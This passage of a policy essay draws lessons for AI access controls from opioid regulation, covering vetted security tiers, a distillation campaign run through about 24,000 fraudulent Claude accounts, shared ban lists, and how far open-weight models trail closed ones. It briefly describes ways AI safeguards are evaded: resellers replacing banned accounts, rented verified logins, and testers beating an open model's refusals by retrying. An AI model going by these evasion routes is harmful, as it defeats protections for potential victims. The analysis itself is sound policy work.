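Florida was the best-known centre of the trade. In 2010 and 2011 the state began registering pain clinics and barred most doctors from selling strong opioids from their offices, while state and federal officers raided clinics. Many clinics closed, and deaths involving oxycodone fell. It is hard to say how much the closures contributed, because the state's prescription database and a tamper-resistant version of OxyContin, a leading oxycodone brand, were introduced at about the same time.

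Other states passed similar laws, and Dickson-Gomez and colleagues count 11 states with them. These laws stop pain clinics from dispensing opioids and require medical examinations and follow-up. A pharmacist outside the clinic then sees the prescription, adding a second gatekeeper who doesn't profit from the clinic's fees.

Pill mills also show why average accuracy can be misleading. If 99 of 100 gatekeepers reject every malicious applicant and one accepts anybody, average accuracy is high, but attackers talk to each other and will all go to the one that accepts them. For AI, that gatekeeper could be a careless developer or a reseller that takes any customer who pays.

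### The restricted programme for fast-acting fentanyl

Medicine's closest equivalent to an access tier is probably a programme for fentanyl products absorbed through the mouth or nose. These products treat sudden pain in cancer patients who are *opioid-tolerant*, meaning that they already take opioids around the clock and their bodies have become used to them. In people who are not opioid-tolerant, any dose could cause fatal breathing problems.

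From March 2012, doctors, pharmacies, distributors and patients had to enrol before they could handle the products. Doctors and pharmacists completed training, and patients signed an agreement about the risks. By its fifth year, the programme had enrolled 8,151 prescribers and over 42,000 patients.

*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) draws on 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the strategy, obtained under freedom-of-information law. The training seems to have taught prescribers the risk. In a survey a year after the launch, 87 per cent of them knew that the products were unsafe for patients who were not tolerant. But in a report dated December 2015, the manufacturers found from insurance claims that 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51 per cent) were not tolerant. A later analysis put the figure between 34.6 and 55.4 per cent,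 depending on the product.

Those figures could be too high, because claims may miss opioids that a patient received in hospital or paid for in cash. The FDA asked the manufacturers to validate their method. Even if half of the apparent mistakes were data errors, about a quarter of patients would still have been unsuitable. In the terms of the invented example, the programme was admitting a large share of the people it was meant to keep out.

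After the first annual report, manufacturers and some doctors complained to the FDA that the rules restricted clinical judgement. The FDA then changed one of the statements that doctors had to sign. The old wording was "My patient is opioid tolerant". The new wording said that the doctor understood which patients count as tolerant, so a doctor could sign it truthfully while prescribing to a patient who wasn't.

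The manufacturers, who earned money from every prescription, were also responsible for finding doctors who broke the rules, and could warn, suspend or remove them. Rollman and colleagues note that in five years the manufacturers reported no case of a doctor prescribing to a non-tolerant patient and no doctor removed for it, although the companies' own analysis of claims suggested thousands of such cases. They had relied on sources such as the programme's standard reports and calls to a help line, which doctors were unlikely to use to report their own improper prescriptions.

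The FDA was slow as well. It first asked for the claims analysis in August 2015, more than three years after the launch. In December 2017 it concluded that the programme was not meeting its overall goal and asked for more analysis.

A study of Medicare patients' prescriptions from 2010 to 2014 found better results for the programme (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019, *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl Prescribing*). Before the programme's launch, an average of 30 per cent of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share dropped by 22.5 per cent at the launch and kept falling by about 2 per cent a month.

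So enrolment improved the sorting somewhat. The starting figure is lower than Rollman's partly because the Medicare study used a more generous test, which counted earlier opioid use from as far back as 90 days. Total prescribing fell by 26.7 per cent at first, but began to rise again after about a year. By the end it was back to its old level with fewer doctors, so the enrolled doctors were prescribing more on average.

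In December 2020 the FDA approved much stricter rules. Doctors had to document a patient's opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription, outpatient pharmacies had to check that it hadn't changed each time they dispensed, and outpatients had to join a registry, according to the FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* (2024). The rules addressed the right problem, but it is hard to know how well they worked. Fewer than 150 patients were still using the products when the manufacturers announced the end of production in August 2024.

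The FDA had not asked manufacturers to discontinue the fentanyl painkillers. Pain News Network's *Cancer Patients Abandoned When Fentanyl Painkillers Discontinued* quotes a complaint that red tape kept doctors from prescribing them, but gives the main manufacturer's finances, including the cost of opioid lawsuits, as the most likely reason they were discontinued.

### Why some checks worked better

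The table compares these controls on the features that seem to matter most.

| Control | What the gatekeeper had to do | Who could see across gatekeepers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocodone in Schedule II | Write a new prescription each time | Nobody new | Fewer tablets; no evidence of better sorting |
| Database, no duty to check | Nothing | Any doctor who chose to look | No effect on signs of misuse |
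| Database with a duty to check | Look up the patient | The doctor, before prescribing | Signs of misuse fell |
| Fentanyl programme, 2012 | Train, enrol and sign | Manufacturers, who looked at claims years later | Some improvement, but many unsuitable patients |
| Fentanyl programme, 2020 | Document tolerance for every outpatient prescription | A patient registry | Unclear |

The evidence is strongest for a duty to check, because researchers could compare databases with and without one. The case for shared records is nearly as strong, since a doctor with a duty to check needs something to look up. Penalties are harder to judge. The fentanyl programme had penalties but nobody used them, and the Florida authorities closed clinics while also changing several other rules. A duty nobody enforces would probably become like the voluntary system that failed, but none of these studies tests that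 directly.

The fentanyl programme also had an advantage that AI companies mostly lack, because pharmacists could have confirmed much of a patient's tolerance at the counter from records of recent prescriptions. There is no such record of an applicant's intentions, so an AI company does best when it can check a fact instead. For example, it can only guess whether a tester will behave well, but the tester can prove control of a website by placing a file on it.

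Anthropic's Red Team tier asks a company to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is a promise about future conduct, similar to the doctor's signature. The 2020 fentanyl rules suggest a stronger version, in which the tester files the client's permission before each job and the model refuses to work on any other system. This would be slower, and a forger could still defeat it, but producing a false document for each target takes more work than producing one false application.

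People can also change after they pass a check. Dickson-Gomez and colleagues interviewed 148 people in three states who used heroin or illicit fentanyl, or misused prescription opioids. Of the 134 who began with prescription opioids, 64 had started on drugs prescribed to them. Some had serious injuries and needed the pills at first. Because everyone in the sample had gone on to misuse opioids, the study can't show how often this happens to patients. But no check at the first appointment could have identified these people, because they weren't misusing anything yet. A security tester who loses a job or runs up debts after being approved poses the same problem, which only later checks or monitoring can catch.

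### Fraudulent accounts on Claude

Unlike a pharmacist, an AI company can keep checking customers after it has let them in. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that such monitoring had revealed three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their aim was *distillation*, training one model on another's answers so that it picks up some of the same abilities.

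Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, which ran large networks of accounts on Anthropic's own service and on other companies' cloud platforms. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Sixteen million exchanges spread evenly over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The prompts were often ordinary too. Anthropic's example prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, a request nobody would refuse. The abuse became visible only when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in step with one another. A patient who visits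 five doctors is hard to detect for the same reason, because each doctor sees only a reasonable request.

Anthropic says it traced each campaign to a particular company with high confidence, using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms that had seen the same activity. It detected MiniMax's campaign, the largest at over 13 million exchanges, while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Monitoring therefore worked, but only after a great deal of copying.

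Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters most often exploited these routes to set up false accounts. The routes are meant to give easier terms to people who deserve them, many of whom can't show a long business record. That attracts impostors with a plausible story, and a company that tightens the checks to keep them out will lose some real students and researchers as well.

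This episode is weaker evidence about the vetted tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI run for security work. Opening 20,000 accounts is much harder if each one needs a passport and a live selfie. But identity checks are less effective against a reseller who rents a verified person's login, or a thief who steals one. The company sees a name it approved, and has to notice that the behaviour, device or location has changed. The stronger logins that both companies require make theft harder, but they don't help much if the owner is selling access.

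Distillation is also unusually easy to spot, since it needs huge numbers of answers. A pattern that takes thousands of requests to appear would show up long after the ransom gang had its one exploit. Monitoring is therefore a better safeguard against distillation, spam and large-scale fraud than against a single dangerous answer. Most of the protection against a single dangerous answer has to come from screening users before they get access and from limiting what the model will do for those who are approved.

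### Sharing records between AI companies

An attacker can apply to five AI companies, much as a patient can visit five doctors. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation attacks with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. These indicators help a company recognise an operation that another has already found. This is closer to police forces exchanging intelligence than to a prescription database, which holds a history for each named patient that a doctor can check before deciding whether to prescribe.

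The invented example shows the benefits and drawbacks of a fuller system. Suppose that five companies each use the check described earlier, that their mistakes are independent, and that all 10,000 people apply to all five. Each company could decide alone, or the first company's approval or rejection could apply at all five.

| | Each company decides alone | First decision counts everywhere |
|---|---|---|
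| Attackers who get in somewhere, out of 100 | 41 | 10 |
| Honest applicants shut out everywhere, out of 9,900 | Almost none | 990 |

Sharing rejections keeps out three-quarters of the attackers who would otherwise have got in, but one company's mistake then bars a legitimate user from the whole industry. The first column makes the present system look better than it is, because an honest tester without a certificate may well fail all five checks for that reason. Rejections are also poor information to share, because they don't always mean the applicant did anything wrong. Anthropic may turn applicants down because of the laws they operate under or because they serve military customers.

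A list of customers banned for proven misuse would be much better. It would contain far fewer honest people, and each entry could come with evidence and a right of appeal. The prescription databases are also a useful model because they record what patients received and leave the decision to the doctor. AI companies could similarly tell each other which identities already hold high-level access, so that a fifth company would know to question someone who had obtained it from four others. They would have to avoid revealing what customers were working on, since a hospital's record of its own security flaws would be valuable to a ransomware gang.

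A prescription database works partly because most patients use one identity for their doctor, pharmacy and insurer. The people behind the 24,000 accounts could discard a name whenever Anthropic banned it, so a shared list would need both names and identifiers that are harder to replace, such as payment details and verified identity documents.

Somebody would also have to make companies check the list. Doctors mostly didn't check their database when doing so was voluntary, even though their own patients might die. An AI company that checks risks losing the customer to one that doesn't, and the victims of a bad decision will usually be strangers. Requiring every company to check the list before granting high-level access would remove the competitive disadvantage. The rule would still need an inspector with access to the approval records, because the fentanyl manufacturers also had a duty to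 look for misuse, and they reported none.

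## Whether people who are blocked stop or switch

An AI company that turns away a ransom gang prevents an attack only if the gang can't get what it needs elsewhere. The company rarely learns which model the owner of a closed account tries next, just as a doctor who refuses a prescription rarely learns whether the patient bought heroin instead.

### When a control reduces harm

Suppose that an average blocked user would have done harm *h*<sub>1</sub> with the controlled product, and that one who switches does harm *h*<sub>2</sub> with a substitute. A share *w* of blocked users switch, and the rest stop. The control then reduces harm only when

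*w* × *h*<sub>2</sub> < *h*<sub>1</sub>

If the substitute is half as harmful as the original, the control reduces total harm even when everybody switches. If it is four times as harmful, the control increases total harm when more than a quarter of blocked users switch. The table shows three invented cases. In each case, 1,000 users are blocked, and every one of them would have done one unit of harm a year with the original product.

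| Share who switch | Yearly harm per switcher | Harm without the control | Harm with the control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 400 | −600 |
| 20% | 3 | 1,000 | 600 | −400 |
| 40% | 3 | 1,000 | 1,200 | +200 |

Misuse of the controlled product falls by the same amount in all three cases. But the control works in the first, even though 800 people switch, and backfires in the third, even though 600 people stop. The fall in misuse is usually the easiest thing for a company or regulator to measure, but they can't tell from it whether the control worked.

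These figures also leave out people who haven't started yet. In the third case, suppose another 100 people would have taken up the product each year without the control. If the control permanently deters them, it prevents 100 units of harm in the first year, 200 in the second and 300 in the third. Existing users still do an extra 200 units of harm a year, so after three years the control has prevented as much harm as it has added, and from then on it has prevented more.

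This works only if the newcomers avoid the substitute too. If half of them start on it, every 100 newcomers do 150 units of harm a year rather than 100, and the control never makes up for the early harm. A good control can therefore look bad at first, but anyone who promises later benefits needs evidence that fewer people are starting.

### The reformulation of OxyContin

Purdue Pharma's OxyContin tablets release a large dose of oxycodone over 12 hours. People who defeated the slow release got the whole dose at once, which made the drug more attractive to misuse and more dangerous. In April 2010 Purdue introduced a tablet that was harder to tamper with, and in August it stopped shipping the old one to pharmacies. Patients who took the drug as directed got the same pain relief as before, but the new design couldn't stop anybody from swallowing too many tablets.

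In a national household survey, misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. But over the same years, heroin overdose deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. They had been fairly steady since 1999.

Florida's crackdown on pill mills and stricter prescription databases came at about the same time as the new tablet, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the tablet was responsible. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compares states to separate these causes. The new tablet reached every state at once, but it mattered more where more people had misused the old one. Before 2010, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a given year ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. If the new tablet pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in states like Rhode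 Island, a pattern that a cause affecting the whole country equally would not have produced.

Their basic model was

*Y*<sub>st</sub> = *α*<sub>s</sub> + *γ*<sub>t</sub> + *δ*<sub>t</sub> × *Oxy*<sub>s</sub> + *ε*<sub>st</sub>

where *Y*<sub>st</sub> is the number of deaths per 100,000 people in state *s* and year *t*, and *Oxy*<sub>s</sub> is the state's rate of OxyContin misuse before 2010. The term *α*<sub>s</sub> accounts for lasting differences between states, *γ*<sub>t</sub> for anything that affected the whole country that year, and *ε*<sub>st</sub> for whatever the model can't explain. That leaves *δ*<sub>t</sub>, the extra deaths in each year that went with one more percentage point of earlier misuse, compared with 2009.

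For heroin, *δ*<sub>t</sub> was close to zero in every year before the change, so trends had been similar in states with high and low OxyContin misuse. It began to rise in 2011 and was larger in 2012 and 2013.

Each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse was associated with a 0.8-point fall in misuse and with 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people by 2013. That is about 3.1 more deaths per 100,000 people for each one-point fall in misuse. Since one point is 1,000 people in every 100,000, there were roughly three extra heroin deaths a year for every 1,000 people who stopped misusing OxyContin.

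That figure is an estimate of *w* × *h*<sub>2</sub>, counted in heroin deaths. To save lives on balance, the new tablet would have had to prevent more than three other overdose deaths a year among the same 1,000 people. Alpert and colleagues found some signs of fewer deaths from the group of opioids that includes oxycodone, but no fall in overdose deaths overall. Their estimates of the change in all overdose deaths were slightly above zero and too imprecise to rule out a modest rise or fall.

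Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, also blamed the new tablet. They used a similar comparison but measured each state's exposure by its oxycodone supply. Axios's *Making opioids harder to abuse led to a spike in heroin overdoses* (2018) quotes their working paper: "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death".

Several checks support the conclusion that the new tablet caused the rise in heroin deaths. Most other opioid policies should have affected everyone who misused painkillers, yet painkiller misuse in general didn't predict where heroin deaths would increase. Leaving out Florida made little difference, and changes in heroin prices weren't linked to earlier OxyContin misuse. Alpert and colleagues calculate that the new tablet explains as much as 80 per cent of the growth in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013.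 That estimate is less certain than the comparison between states, because it relies on a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin.

They also cite a survey that asked 153 OxyContin users how they had responded. A third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 per cent of those had moved to heroin, about 23 per cent of the whole sample. Only 3 per cent said they had stopped misusing drugs altogether. But the researchers recruited people from treatment programmes, so they would have missed anyone who quit without help. The true share who stopped was probably higher.

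### What happened after 2013

*The heroin balloon* (American Economic Association, 2018) reports that Alpert still hoped the new tablet would help in the long run, because fewer people might start misusing opioids. It also reports that drug-policy experts call the more familiar pattern the "balloon" effect, because pressure in one place makes the problem bulge out in another.

Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, used data up to 2017 and found that the link between OxyContin misuse before the reformulation and heroin deaths kept growing until 2016. From 2013, states where OxyContin misuse had been most common also had faster growth in deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly illicit fentanyl, and later in deaths involving cocaine.

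By 2013 the new tablet had added an estimated 1.7 overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people, a rise of 14 per cent. By 2017 it had added an estimated total of about 11.6, more than doubling the rate expected without it.

Powell and Pacula argue that people leaving OxyContin enlarged the illegal market, and its suppliers adapted. Dealers began using fentanyl as a cheap filler in bags they sold as heroin, and it then turned up with other drugs. The rise in cocaine deaths was almost entirely among people who had also taken a synthetic opioid. Some of them may never have misused OxyContin, so the simple condition, which counts only blocked users, would omit them. It also treats *h*<sub>2</sub> as fixed, whereas here the substitute became deadlier as more people bought it.

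There was no sign that fewer people started using drugs after the change. In the states most exposed to it, more people entered treatment for heroin for the first time. First-time treatment is an imperfect measure of new addiction, since people can be dependent for years before seeking help, but it is the best evidence available on whether the change had the hoped-for benefit.

The figure of 11.6 deaths is less reliable than the result for heroin up to 2013. It again relies on a comparison with a hypothetical country with no OxyContin misuse. Overdose deaths in that country would have drifted down after 2010, which Powell and Pacula admit may be a result of extrapolating too far. Other differences between states also had seven years to develop. Powell and Pacula think fentanyl followed demand, but traffickers may have set up in some of those states for reasons unrelated to OxyContin.

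### Two objections to blaming the new tablet

Wilson Compton of the National Institute on Drug Abuse and two colleagues argued in a 2016 review that heroin use was already rising. According to Tetrault's summary in *Exploration of the Complex Interrelationship Between Nonmedical Use of Prescription Opioids* (2016), they held that people were moving from pills to heroin before the main policies against careless prescribing. Survey figures in Jones, Logan and colleagues (2015), *Vital Signs*, are consistent with a long rise. Heroin use went from 1.6 per 1,000 people in 2002–2004 to 2.6 in 2011–2013, although the second period came after the new tablet.

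Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths rose slightly from 2007. They reply that a gradual rise doesn't explain why deaths began rising much faster in 2010, or why this happened mainly in states with high OxyContin misuse. Heroin use probably had several causes, and the new tablet made an existing problem much worse.

Compton's review also pointed out that few people who misuse prescription opioids ever move to heroin. MDedge's *Increased heroin use may not be linked to rise in prescription opioid* gives the figure as 3.6 per cent within five years. But 3.6 per cent of the 10.3 million Americans who misused prescription opioids in 2014 is still about 370,000 people. Tetrault adds that the switch happens mostly among frequent users and people who are already addicted. The people who had been tampering with OxyContin were probably more like this group than like someone who takes a relative's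 leftover pill.

Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) raise a different doubt in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments and the release*, a study of 9,419 opioid deaths in West Virginia from 2005 to 2020. They asked which date best explained the shift from deaths involving prescription pills to deaths involving heroin and fentanyl. The best fit was the third quarter of 2011, when tablet shipments to the state peaked, a year after OxyContin was reformulated. Most of the opioid tablets shipped to the state from 2006 to 2014 were hydrocodone or generic oxycodone, so the reformulation left most of the supply unchanged.

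However, the result depends on how the tablets are counted. When Lundstrom and colleagues weighted them by strength, shipments peaked in late 2012, and that date fitted worse than the release of the new OxyContin. The dates are also close together, given that the method has to allow for a lag of several months. The estimate by Alpert and colleagues stayed positive and significant, at 2.24, when they left out West Virginia, Kentucky and Florida.

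If Lundstrom and colleagues are right, the fall in the overall supply of pills did more than the new tablet to move people to heroin. That would still mean that people switched when they lost access. Interviews by Dickson-Gomez and colleagues also suggest this, although they left out anyone who had stopped. Of the 134 people who had started on prescription opioids, 111 later used heroin or fentanyl, many of them because pills had become scarce and expensive.

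Generic tablets also weakened the effect of reformulation in Canada. Eisenkraft Klein, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, describe how Purdue replaced OxyContin with a tamper-resistant tablet there in 2012, just as its patent was expiring. Six other manufacturers then began making ordinary slow-release oxycodone, so users who disliked the new tablet could still look for a legal product with the same ingredient. In 2015 the Canadian government proposed requiring tamper-resistant versions, a rule against Purdue's rivals in which the company had an obvious commercial interest. The government dropped the plan a year later, and a private member's bill also failed.

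### Opana ER and the outbreak in Indiana

A blocked user can also keep the same drug and take it in a more dangerous way. In 2012 Endo Pharmaceuticals replaced its opioid painkiller Opana ER with a version meant to resist snorting and injecting. The FDA allowed it on the market but refused to let Endo label it an abuse deterrent, because the data didn't show that it would meaningfully reduce abuse (FDA 2017).

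Later data showed that misusers had shifted from snorting the drug to injecting it. Injecting exposes people to HIV and hepatitis C if they share syringes, so *h*<sub>2</sub> was higher than *h*<sub>1</sub> even though the drug was the same. In March 2017 the FDA's advisers voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of the new version no longer outweighed its risks, and in June the agency asked Endo to withdraw it. The FDA had never tried to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of the consequences of abuse. Endo agreed in July (Brennan 2017, *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request*).

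The FDA linked the new version to an HIV outbreak in rural Indiana. The affected county had usually reported fewer than five HIV cases a year. *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* (Conrad, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) reports that investigators had found 135 cases in a community of 4,200 people by April 2015. The total reached 181 by November, and MDedge's *Indiana HIV outbreak linked to injection use of oxymorphone* reports that 159 of those patients had injected extended-release oxymorphone, the type of drug in Opana ER. *HIV Infection Linked to Injection Use of Oxymorphone in Indiana, 2014–2015* (Peters and Pontones) found that a person's risk of infection nearly doubled each time a patient named that person as a syringe-sharing partner.

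But Conrad and colleagues also noted that people in the outbreak most often used tablets without the tamper-resistant design, which makes it hard to blame the redesign for the outbreak. The FDA's evidence of a shift from snorting to injecting is better, though it too compares the periods before and after the change. Together, the outbreak and the FDA's evidence give regulators a reason to monitor how people misuse a redesigned product as well as how much, and to be able to withdraw it.

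### Cutting off the ingredients of methamphetamine

OxyContin users had to adapt because Purdue was the drug's only maker and withdrew the old version everywhere. In an illegal market, suppliers can adapt instead. In 1995 the DEA shut down two companies that may have provided more than half of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine in the United States. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured the results, mostly in California.

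At first, the price of methamphetamine tripled and average purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by half, and the share of arrested people who tested positive for methamphetamine fell by 55 per cent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in violent or property crime.

The price was back to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within 18 months. According to later research cited by Alpert and colleagues, controls on ingredients had such short effects because when officials restricted one ingredient, producers switched to an unregulated one.

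A year with half the usual hospital admissions is still a real benefit. It was temporary because the people making the drug had money, technical knowledge and a strong reason to solve the problem. To sustain it, the authorities would have had to keep finding and closing new suppliers.

### Smaller packs and safer caps

Much weaker obstacles have saved lives when the people they stopped had not planned ahead. In September 1998 the British government limited packs of paracetamol, a common painkiller that can destroy the liver in overdose, to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. It did so because many people who poison themselves act on impulse and use whatever is already in the house.

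Hawton and colleagues (2013), in the *BMJ*, found that after the change, England and Wales had 43 per cent fewer deaths from paracetamol poisoning that were ruled suicide or of undetermined intent, or about 765 fewer over 11 years. Registrations for liver transplants because of paracetamol fell by 61 per cent, but that result disappeared in a more cautious analysis, and the number of transplants performed didn't clearly change.

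If people had changed to another drug, deaths from other kinds of poisoning should have risen. They fell slightly, and adjusting for that fall hardly altered the result. This is a before-and-after study of one country, without the comparison between places that makes the OxyContin research persuasive. But it covered more than a decade, and the drop it found was much larger than the change in other poisonings.

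Child-resistant packaging is an even clearer case. American law has required it for most oral prescription drugs since 1974. *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (Rodgers, 1996) estimated that the requirement cut the death rate from these drugs among children under five by up to 45 per cent, or about 460 fewer deaths by 1992. A package can pass the American standard even if up to a fifth of the children in a test open it after an adult has shown them how.

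### Why some people stop

A toddler who can't open a bottle of pills loses interest and plays with something else. The child never wanted the drug, so *w* is practically zero. A person in a crisis does have an intention, but it may pass. If it does, an obstacle needs to last only as long as the crisis, and even a small one can be enough.

Someone addicted to opioids, by contrast, goes into withdrawal after stopping, so the craving grows the longer the obstacle lasts. Heroin satisfied the same need and was getting cheaper. Dickson-Gomez and colleagues cite street prices that fell from $1,237 a gram in 1992 to $465 in 2012. In rural Kentucky, where they suspect heroin was harder to get, only 9 of the 20 people who had started on pills moved to heroin or fentanyl, compared with 83 per cent of the whole sample. Twenty people are too few to prove that availability made the difference, and some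 of them said heroin was easy to find.

So *w* depends largely on how long the person's motive lasts and how much time and trouble the nearest substitute takes. Methamphetamine chemists had a lasting motive but needed some months to find new ingredients, and the control worked for roughly that long.

Neither of these determines *h*<sub>2</sub>. Heroin was deadlier than the pills it replaced, partly because buyers couldn't know what was in it. If OxyContin users had moved to something safer, the same amount of switching would have counted as a success.

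### Which AI misusers resemble each group

The comparisons that follow are inferences from the drug cases, not findings about AI users.

The AI user most like the toddler is someone who would do harm by mistake. An amateur programmer might ask an AI agent to test a stranger's website for flaws without realising that this can be a crime. A warning, or a request for proof that the user controls the site, would probably stop the programmer, who never wanted to break into anything.

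Some misuse is impulsive. A man who wants a fake intimate image of a former partner after an argument might give up if a chatbot refuses, or if the service makes him show identification and wait a day. Limits on the size of paracetamol packs suggest that such obstacles can do a lot of good even though a persistent person could get round them. But if a quick search leads him to an app made for undressing people in photographs, he could make the image before he calms down. Obstacles in general-purpose products will therefore work better if governments also act against those apps.

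The ransom gang is more like the methamphetamine chemists, because it makes money from its attacks and can spend weeks looking for another tool, such as an open-weight model. The resellers who kept replacing their banned Claude accounts are also like the chemists. A company should expect most of these people to switch, and should value its controls mainly for the delay and expense they cause.

Blocking people who then switch can still be worthwhile, because AI substitutes may be weaker than the product a company withholds, whereas heroin was stronger than OxyContin. Suppose a gang could break into ten companies a year with the best available model and six with its next choice. Blocking the gang from the best model prevents four break-ins a year, even though *w* is 1. The benefit shrinks as the alternatives improve and disappears when they are just as good.

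Monitoring can lower *h*<sub>1</sub>. If the AI company would have noticed the gang and helped the police stop it after three break-ins, *h*<sub>1</sub> is three, not ten. If the gang is blocked and switches to a private copy of a weaker model, where nobody can see its requests, the block leads to six break-ins instead of three. No company can knowingly let criminals continue just to watch them, but for users who are merely suspicious, limited access with close monitoring could be safer than a ban.

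A person who wants to make a dangerous virus probably has a motive as lasting as the gang's, but may have no good substitute for the model. Scientific papers are available to everyone, but someone who could do the work from papers alone wouldn't need much help from a model. For this group, a control might prevent a great deal of harm while no comparable model is freely available, and much less once one is.

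Two later effects of the OxyContin change could also have counterparts in AI. Beginners who try hacking only because a chatbot makes it easy might never start if access takes effort, a lasting benefit that early figures would miss. But blocked users who are willing to pay could support a market in unrestricted models. Those models would then also be available to someone with a grudge who would never have built one himself.

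An AI company can't tell from its own records whether the people it blocks stop or switch. If it tightens access and sees fewer requests for exploits, that shows only that people are using its model less for this purpose, just as the 40 per cent fall in OxyContin misuse showed only that people were misusing OxyContin less. To learn whether the gangs stopped or switched, somebody would have to count attacks on hospitals and other targets, whatever tool the attackers used. The best test would copy the comparison between states. If total attacks fell most in the countries or industries whose attackers had relied most on the restricted model, the control probably caused the fall.

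## Whether AI can be kept behind a controlled channel

If somebody has published a good enough model, a ransom gang that one AI company turns away can download it and run it privately. Purdue could change what people misused by stopping shipments of the old OxyContin, because every tablet came from the company. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do the same, since each downloaded copy works indefinitely and anyone who has one can make more.

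Once a model is running on somebody else's machine, its developer can no longer check users' identities, monitor use, apply classifiers or withdraw access. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, made most of these points about earlier models and described how little it helps to take a copy down. Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, removed GPT-4Chan, which its creator had trained to write hate speech. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and it was still available elsewhere.

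AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a model keeps its trained refusals after its weights are published, but that anyone who has the weights can often remove them easily. When one open model refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. AISI also lists benefits of open weights. For example, a hospital that runs its own copy sends no data to the developer, and nobody can change or discontinue the model it depends on.

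### How far open models trail closed ones

Delivery controls on the best closed models therefore work only until an open model catches up. To estimate how long that takes, researchers usually test an open model and look up when a closed model first did as well. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the lag as

*L* = *D* − *T*

where *D* is the open model's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model reached the same score. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on one index of general ability. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and nobody could say how long an open model would take to get there. A company deciding whether to restrict its newest model needs that second number, and past lags are only a guide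 to it.

Estimates of open models' general lag differ. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index, which combines many tests. Its *Open-weight models* puts the previous estimate, from October 2025, at about three months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability, based on several tests combined, was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2.

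The choice of tests probably explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a test they have seen, deliberately or not. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

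In July, AISI tested hacking with 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or analysing compiled software, and with longer attacks on simulated networks. It allowed five attempts at each short task. The longer attacks included a 32-step attack on a company that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best models from four months earlier, but on the 32-step attack it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so GLM-5.2's lag was below that range on the short tasks and near the short end of it on the long attack.

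The newest estimate covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the model's score on Epoch's index of hacking ability matched the best closed models' scores from six to seven months earlier.

| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
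| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

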